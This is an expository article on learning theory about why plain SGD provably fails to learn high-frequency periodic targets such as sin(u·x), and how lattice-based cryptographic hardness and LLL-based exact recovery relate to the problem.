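Statistical-query lower bounds assume worst-case errors in the query answers, and bounds for noisy gradient descent, such as those in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, assume independent Gaussian noise. The only noise in plain SGD comes from the samples, so bounds that assume other noise can be badly wrong about how much data it needs. Barzilai and Shamir collected examples of this and proved lower bounds for unmodified SGD. Their main application is the target sin(u·x), a wave along a hidden direction u.

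### Problems that statistical queries overestimate

Suppose the label copies one unknown bit out of d = 10,000 random ±1 bits. Each wrong bit agrees with the label on all n samples with probability 2^(−n), so 20 samples identify the right bit with about 99 per cent probability. Amid and Warmuth showed in 2020 that SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network also finds the right bit in order log d steps.

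To model a gradient, Barzilai and Shamir let the learner request the mean of a vector of length at most 1, and let the oracle return any vector within distance τ of that mean. The natural query is y·x/√d. Its mean is 0.01 in the position of the copied bit and 0 elsewhere, so an oracle with a tolerance of 0.01 can answer with the zero vector. The Parseval argument for parities shows that each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates out of d, so the learner needs at least τ²d/2 queries. At 1/τ² samples per query, that is 5,000 samples, 250 times the number actually needed.

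The mistake comes from measuring noise by its total length. With 20 samples, the average of y·x/√d has a sampling error of length 0.22, about 22 times the length of the mean. But that error spreads over 9,999 coordinates and is typically only about 0.002 in each, while the copied coordinate equals 0.01 in every sample. An oracle allowed an error of the same length can put all of it on the copied coordinate and erase the signal.

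The example depends on the vector version of the oracle. One ordinary query per bit, with a tolerance of 1/3, takes only 262 samples, and this number grows like log d, as it should. The example mainly shows that a prediction can depend heavily on how the oracle measures error.

Two other cases come from statistics. The first is estimating the mean of random d × d matrices whose operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, is at most 1. Averaging about log d samples estimates the mean to any fixed accuracy in that norm, and SGD on a suitable linear loss computes the average. But by a 2019 lower bound from Li, Nikolov and others, a statistical-query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of one over a polynomial in d, which people would read as a polynomial number of samples.

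The second is a form of tensor PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction in noisy arrays of numbers. Each sample is the matrix vvᵀ, for a hidden unit vector v, plus independent Gaussian noise in every entry. Averaging n samples shrinks the operator norm of the noise to about 2√(d/n), while vvᵀ has norm 1, so order d samples reveal v. A statistical-query bound by Dudeja and Hsu predicts that order d² are needed. For d = 1,000, that is a million samples instead of a few thousand. A gradient method for this problem starts near a saddle point, where the gradient is so small that a statistical-query oracle can cancel it, though real sampling noise does not do so systematically.

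SGD or a close variant solves all of these problems quickly, so they don't show whether SGD fails on the problems that people believe to be hard.

### Why a sine wave gives almost no gradient

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and u has length √d. When d = 100, u·x has a standard deviation of 10, so the label sin(u·x) completes a full wave every 0.63 units along the hidden direction. This target is a continuous analogue of parity. For an odd number of ±1 bits, sin(π/2 × their sum) equals the parity up to a fixed sign, because flipping one bit changes the sum by 2 and reverses the sign of the sine.

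Suppose a neuron's weights w have cosine ρ with u. Once w·x is known, the rest of u·x is still Gaussian with standard deviation √(d(1−ρ²)), which covers many waves. Averaging the sine over them multiplies it by

exp(−d(1−ρ²)/2).

No function of w·x with mean square 1 can have a larger correlation with the label than this. For 100 input dimensions and a typical random ρ of 0.1, the factor is about 3 × 10⁻²².

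The target has information exponent 1 because the sine correlates with u·x, but that correlation is only √d·e^(−d/2). The exponent predicts how hard a target is to learn only when the target stays fixed as d grows, and here the sine's frequency increases with d.

Shamir's paper with the result on whitened data also describes the loss for a similar problem. The target is cos(2πw*·x), and the model is a single neuron cos(2πw·x) trained with the squared loss. In his two-dimensional example, with w* = (2, 2), the only critical points are a maximum at w = 0 and the two global minima at w* and −w*, so there are no bad local minima. But the loss is almost exactly 1 nearly everywhere. It is 0.7 per cent below 1 at half a unit from w*, and only three parts in a billion below 1 at one unit.

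Shamir also proved that, for Gaussian inputs and any model, the gradient at a given point hardly depends on the hidden direction. If w* is a random vector of length R, the variance of the gradient over the choice of w* is exponentially small in the smaller of d and R². A method that receives each gradient with a similarly small error therefore returns the same output for nearly every w* unless it takes exponentially many steps. *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (2025) adds a lower bound for correlational queries and gives an efficient quantum algorithm for the same regime.

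Shamir's proof lets the oracle choose the tiny errors in the gradient, but in plain SGD the errors come from random sampling. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) distinguishes two ways a gradient can be useless. It can vary too little from one target to another, as in Shamir's theorem, or it can vary so much from batch to batch that the noise hides the signal. A lower bound for plain SGD has to combine the two by showing that sampling noise does not itself lead the weights to the target.

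### Training as a random walk

For a single neuron, the gradient on sample x_t is a_t·x_t, where a_t is the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's input w·x_t. After T steps,

w_T = w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T).

If the a_t were constants and the inputs Gaussian, this would be a random walk with no preferred direction, and its cosine with any fixed u would be about 1/√d. In training, however, a_t depends on x_t and on every earlier sample. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the cosine still stays small, provided that the average gradient is tiny and that rare, extreme values of a_t do not dominate the updates.

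The reason is a comparison of two growth rates. Each input has length about √d, so the length of w grows like η√(T·d·mean(a²)). The movement along u grows at most like η√T·max|a|. Dividing the second by the first gives a cosine of about √(κ/d), where

κ = max(a²)/mean(a²)

is the gradient condition number. For a ReLU neuron trained on the sine with the correlation loss, |a| is at most 1 and the mean of a² is about ¼, so κ is about 4. With 10,000 inputs, the cosine then stays around 0.02. If a were 1 on one sample in a million and 0 otherwise, κ would be a million, the estimate would exceed 1, and the argument would give nothing.

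The average gradient also pushes w towards u. If the average gradient has length at most ψ, this push adds up to about ψ√(T/d) to the cosine after T steps. The contribution can reach the random level of 1/√d only when T is of order 1/ψ².

### The general theorem

The full result covers any model that receives the input only through Wx, where W is the m × d weight matrix of the first layer. The rest of the model can have any structure, and methods other than SGD can train it. The target may depend on r hidden directions instead of one. The alignment ρ is the largest cosine between a direction in the row space of W and a direction in the span of the hidden directions. It is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they share a direction.

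The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The inputs have mean zero, no heavy tails in any direction, and a squared length close to a fixed multiple of d. Gaussian inputs and uniform ±1 bits both qualify.
- The starting weights in the first layer are independent, with mean zero, variance 1/d and light tails.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to Wx never exceeds a constant length G.
- The average gradient has length at most ψ(ρ) when the alignment is ρ, for some increasing function ψ.
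- The condition number κ stays below a stated value throughout. With m neurons, κ is G² divided by the smallest mean square that the gradient with respect to Wx has in any direction, at any step.

SGD takes one fresh sample per step. Suppose d is at least of order κ²m²·log²T, and the learning rate is at most of order 1/(κ²√(md·log T)), where the logarithms also contain d, r and the failure probability. Then with high probability the alignment stays below

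A = C·√(κmr·log T/d)

for the first 1/ψ(A)² steps, where C is a constant.

Barzilai and Shamir analyze SGD without keeping the weights on a sphere or shrinking the learning rate so fast that SGD turns into gradient flow. Their theorem's learning rates are large by the standards of this literature. With d = 1,000 input dimensions and one neuron, a learning rate of 1/√d is about 0.03, and a single update can change the neuron's input on the sample used for that update by about 30, compared with a typical starting value of 1.

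### Exponentially many steps without progress

For the sine target, Barzilai and Shamir consider the two-layer network

f(x) = σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(w_m·x),

with Gaussian starting weights of variance 1/d, Gaussian inputs, the correlation loss and a learning rate of at most 1/d. The activation σ must have a bounded derivative whose mean square does not vanish however large the weights become. ReLU, GeLU, softplus and the sine itself qualify. The paper also lists the logistic sigmoid, which seems to be a mistake, since the sigmoid's derivative is close to zero on most inputs once the weights are large.

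The theorem holds for all d above some unspecified size. With probability at least 1 − 2m·exp(−d^(1/3)), the loss changes during the first exp(d^(1/3)) steps by at most exp(−Cd) times the combined size of the neurons' outputs, where C is a constant. The weights can grow over these steps, but not nearly enough to offset the factor exp(−Cd).

| Inputs d | Steps covered, exp(d^(1/3)) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22,000 |
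| 10,000 | 2.3 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

At 1,000 inputs the guarantee is weak, and it applies only if the unspecified minimum number of inputs is below 1,000. The true time is probably far longer. The size of the gradient alone would give a lower bound of about e^d/d steps, but controlling the random walk requires d to exceed a multiple of log²T, which limits the number of steps T to roughly exp(√d). The exponent 1/3 in the guarantee is a convenient choice, and any exponent below 1/2 would work.

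The lower bound holds for any width polynomial in d. The correlation loss is a sum of one term per neuron, so no neuron's training affects another's. The proof applies the general theorem to each neuron and adds up the failure probabilities. Even a network of sine neurons fails, although a single sine neuron with the right weights would match the target exactly. The theorem does not cover the squared loss, which couples the neurons.

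Barzilai and Shamir believe theirs is the first proof that plain SGD fails on periodic targets. Their general theorem allows ±1 inputs, but they apply it only to Gaussian inputs and do not derive a corresponding theorem for parities of bits.

### Fixed targets and the power d^(k−1)

The same method gives polynomial bounds when the target does not change with d. Let k be the target's information exponent. At alignment ρ, the average gradient on one neuron is of order ρ^(k−1). With ρ near 1/√d, the bound of 1/ψ² steps becomes d^(k−1), up to constant and logarithmic factors. For k = 1, a separate argument gives a bound of order d.

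Ben Arous and colleagues found the same number for SGD on the sphere. Their proof requires a learning rate of at most about d^(−k/2) for k ≥ 2, while the new one allows about d^(−1/2). For k = 4 and 1,000 inputs, the limits are about 0.000001 and 0.03. The larger limit matters because SGD with large steps can behave quite differently from gradient flow, which the older analysis effectively follows. The network can also have many neurons, since the number grows only logarithmically with the width.

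The lower bound for unmodified SGD requires a bounded target with a square-integrable derivative. The function z²·exp(−z²), with k = 4, meets both conditions, so its d³ bound holds for unmodified SGD too. The polynomial z³ − 3z does not, because it is unbounded. The bound also applies only to the correlation loss with a fresh sample at each step. Reusing samples or transforming the labels avoids it.

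### Deep networks

For deep networks and r hidden directions, the bound on the number of steps becomes, up to constants and logarithms,

(d/(κmrk))^(k−1).

One example is the product of the tanh of four perpendicular projections of x, which has k = 4 because no group of three or fewer factors correlates with the product. With d = 10⁶ inputs, ten neurons in the first layer and κ = 4, the formula gives about 4 billion steps, whereas d³ alone would give 10¹⁸. The exponent is right as d grows, but the other factors make the bound much smaller at realistic sizes.

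The number of inputs must also exceed a multiple of m². For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, which have 784 inputs, the first layer would need fewer than 28 neurons, and other factors reduce the number further. Two-layer networks avoid this restriction because their neurons don't interact under the correlation loss, whereas later layers in a deeper network can combine the neurons in complicated ways.

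The more serious gap concerns the bound on κ. Barzilai and Shamir prove that κ stays bounded for the two-layer networks above, but they assume it for deep networks. They argue that κ should not grow with d, because it depends only on the m numbers in Wx, and that techniques such as batch normalisation and skip connections keep gradients well behaved in practice. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since a single ReLU neuron that is off for every input receives no gradient, which makes κ infinite.

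This is why the theorem does not apply to the networks that simulate arbitrary learning algorithms. Their memory weights receive no gradient at most steps and a large one when a bit has to change, so the networks learn only through the rare events that the theorem excludes. Their starting weights also contain a program, whereas the theorem requires independent random weights. It is still unknown whether κ becomes large only in such artificial constructions. If ordinary deep networks also develop neurons with rare, large gradients, the theorem does not limit them.

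### Noisy labels and lattices

A different approach limits every efficient algorithm, including SGD with any loss, any architecture and any reuse of samples. It requires noise in the labels and an assumption from cryptography. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied the labels

y = cos(2πγ·(w·x)) + error,

where w is a hidden unit vector, the inputs are Gaussian, and an adversary chooses each error between −β and β. The frequency γ is the number of waves per unit of distance. The difficulty depends on β in a surprising way.

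| Largest label error β | Learning the wave when γ is at least 2√d and polynomial in d |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | impossible, since the adversary can make every label 0 |
| a small constant | possible from order d·log(γ/β) samples in exponential time |
| one over a polynomial in d | no polynomial-time method if a lattice problem is hard |
| exp(−d^c) with c below 1 | conjectured to be hard |
| at most exp(−(d log d)³) | polynomial time from d + 1 samples |

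The exponential-time method is another grid search over directions. Because it needs so few samples, the difficulty in the third row is purely computational.

The hardness proof uses a problem that Bruna and others had introduced, called continuous learning with errors. Each sample is a Gaussian input x with the number

z = γ·(w·x) + a little Gaussian noise (mod 1).

The task is to tell these samples from ones in which z is uniformly random. Bruna and others proved that, for γ of at least 2√d, an efficient method for this task would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in any lattice. A lattice is the grid of points formed by whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. Cryptographers believe that finding nearly shortest vectors in high-dimensional lattices is hard even for quantum computers.

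We can apply a cosine learner to this problem by replacing each z with cos(2πz). The whole number that the modulo operation removed doesn't affect the cosine, and the small noise changes it only slightly, so the new labels are noisy cosine labels of the right kind. If z was random, the labels carry no information about x, and no predictor beats a constant. A learner that beats a constant therefore distinguishes the two kinds of sample. The argument works for every smooth enough periodic function, and it covers learners that improve only slightly on guessing. Li and colleagues later used a similar wave in their result on teacher networks with Gaussian label noise.

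The wave in the SGD theorem has a frequency of √d/(2π) waves per unit, about a thirteenth of 2√d, so the lattice result does not cover it. Higher-frequency waves give even smaller gradients, so the reason for SGD's failure applies to them too.

Several results in 2026 bear on this assumption. In August, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which known reductions connect to approximate shortest vectors. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) answers no and cites a refutation in the proof checker Lean. Another group's no-go result still stood in October, according to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026). Anthropic's November attack works only on certain structured lattices, while the result of Song and colleagues rests on lattices in general. CIRG considers Anthropic's other findings evidence for the security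 of unstructured lattices.

### Solving the noise-free case

With exact labels, the cosine can be inverted. The arccosine of a label gives the distance z̃ from γ·(w·x) to the nearest whole number, but not the whole number K or the side on which the value lies. So for each sample,

γ·(w·x) = ±z̃ + K.

If the signs and whole numbers were known, d such equations would determine γw. Any d + 1 inputs satisfy a linear relation λ₁x₁ + … + λ_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0, which the learner can compute. Applying the same combination to the equations cancels the unknown w and leaves

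±λ₁z̃₁ ± … ± λ_{d+1}z̃_{d+1} + K₁λ₁ + … + K_{d+1}λ_{d+1} = 0.

All the unknowns here are whole numbers, including the signs, which are 1 or −1. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in lattices, searches for small whole numbers that satisfy such an equation.

Take one input dimension, with γw = 2.3 and the inputs 1.3 and 0.7. The products are 2.99 and 1.61, so the labels reveal the distances 0.01 and 0.39. The inputs satisfy 0.7 × 1.3 − 1.3 × 0.7 = 0, so λ₁ = 0.7 and λ₂ = −1.3. The signs −1 and −1 and the whole numbers 3 and 2 satisfy the equation:

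−0.007 + 0.507 + 2.1 − 2.6 = 0.

The first sample then gives γw = (3 − 0.01)/1.3 = 2.3. In higher dimensions, the main difficulty in the proof is showing that no unrelated small whole numbers also fit.

Song and colleagues prove that this method recovers the direction, up to sign, from d + 1 samples in polynomial time. For ten inputs, the theorem's condition on β requires labels correct to about 5,300 decimal digits, while ordinary computer arithmetic has about 16. Fewer digits may be enough in practice, but the condition explains why noise of ordinary size makes the method fail.

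SGD's failure on exact sine labels therefore does not show that the problem is hard. As with parity, an efficient algorithm can use exact labels in a way that SGD on an ordinary network cannot. If the lattice assumption holds, no efficient method, including SGD, can learn the wave when the labels are noisy and its frequency is high enough.

The lattice method also solves phase retrieval. If the learner sees |w·x| for a hidden vector w of length at least 1, taking the cosine of 2π|w·x| gives the problem above, because the cosine ignores the sign. So d + 1 exact samples are enough to recover w up to its sign, as Andoni, Hsu and others had already shown with a similar algorithm. For d = 1,000, that is 1,001 samples, compared with about 1,130 for the best message-passing method. In general, d samples are not enough, because each of the 2^d ways to assign signs to the measurements gives a vector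 that fits them all, and the learner can't tell which is right unless it knows the length of w.
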